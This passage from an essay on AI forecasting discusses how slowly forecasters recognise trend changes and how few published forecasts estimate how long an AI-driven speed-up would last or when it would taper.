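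It would also be a mistake to correct for past errors by assuming that progress will always beat expectations. Todd's halfway forecasts were too low because the trend had bent upwards, and the same method would produce forecasts that are too high after a bend downwards. If an index had been rising by 15 points a year and slowed to 5, someone who split the difference would predict 10, twice the real gain. Forecasters who have learned from the past 18 months to trust the latest trend would predict 15.

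The record is more useful as evidence of how long forecasters take to notice a change. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, and Todd says he had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025, about 20 months later. If he took that long to recognise a taper, a fast one would end before he noticed it. For example, in the worked example of Ord's four phases, the growth rate falls from near its peak to its initial level in about nine months.

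Superforecasters are also at a disadvantage because they earned their reputation on questions about elections, wars and treaties, where the best guess is often that things will stay roughly as they are. Assuming the same about AI led them to forecast poorly when progress sped up. They might still be right to predict that an explosion won't happen, but their record in geopolitics can't show that they are.

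### What comes after a takeoff

Very few forecasts cover what happens after the period of fastest progress. The AI Futures Project's headline dates end with TED-AI, and Christiano's warnings are about the next year. Mowshowitz goes slightly further, describing recursive self-improvement in earnest as acceleration that people expect to last through at least what would once have been many years of progress. His description sets a minimum for how far the acceleration goes but no maximum.

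AI Impacts' thirty-year questions extend furthest into the future, but they don't cover how long a speed-up would last. Alexander describes two possible outcomes of self-improvement without giving a probability for either. He does estimate how long AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would take to do half of them in practice, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. This is a forecast of adoption, so it would apply whether or not AI had stopped improving.

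Ord thinks progress might flatten off even if AI can do all the research. He expects a superintelligent system to resemble, at first, a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. Running a large company takes experience of crises that come once a decade, and even a million copies of the system couldn't gain that experience before the crises happen. He thinks getting from superintelligence to the competence of a senior professional might take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. AI could therefore keep improving at such jobs long after its raw intelligence had levelled off.

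Davidson and Houlden's simulation is the only one of these forecasts that gives probabilities for the size of an explosion and also includes the limits that end it. They published figures for how many years of progress fit into less than one year, but not for when the growth rate peaks or how quickly it then falls. AI Impacts could add a question about this, asking everyone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is likely how many years it will last.
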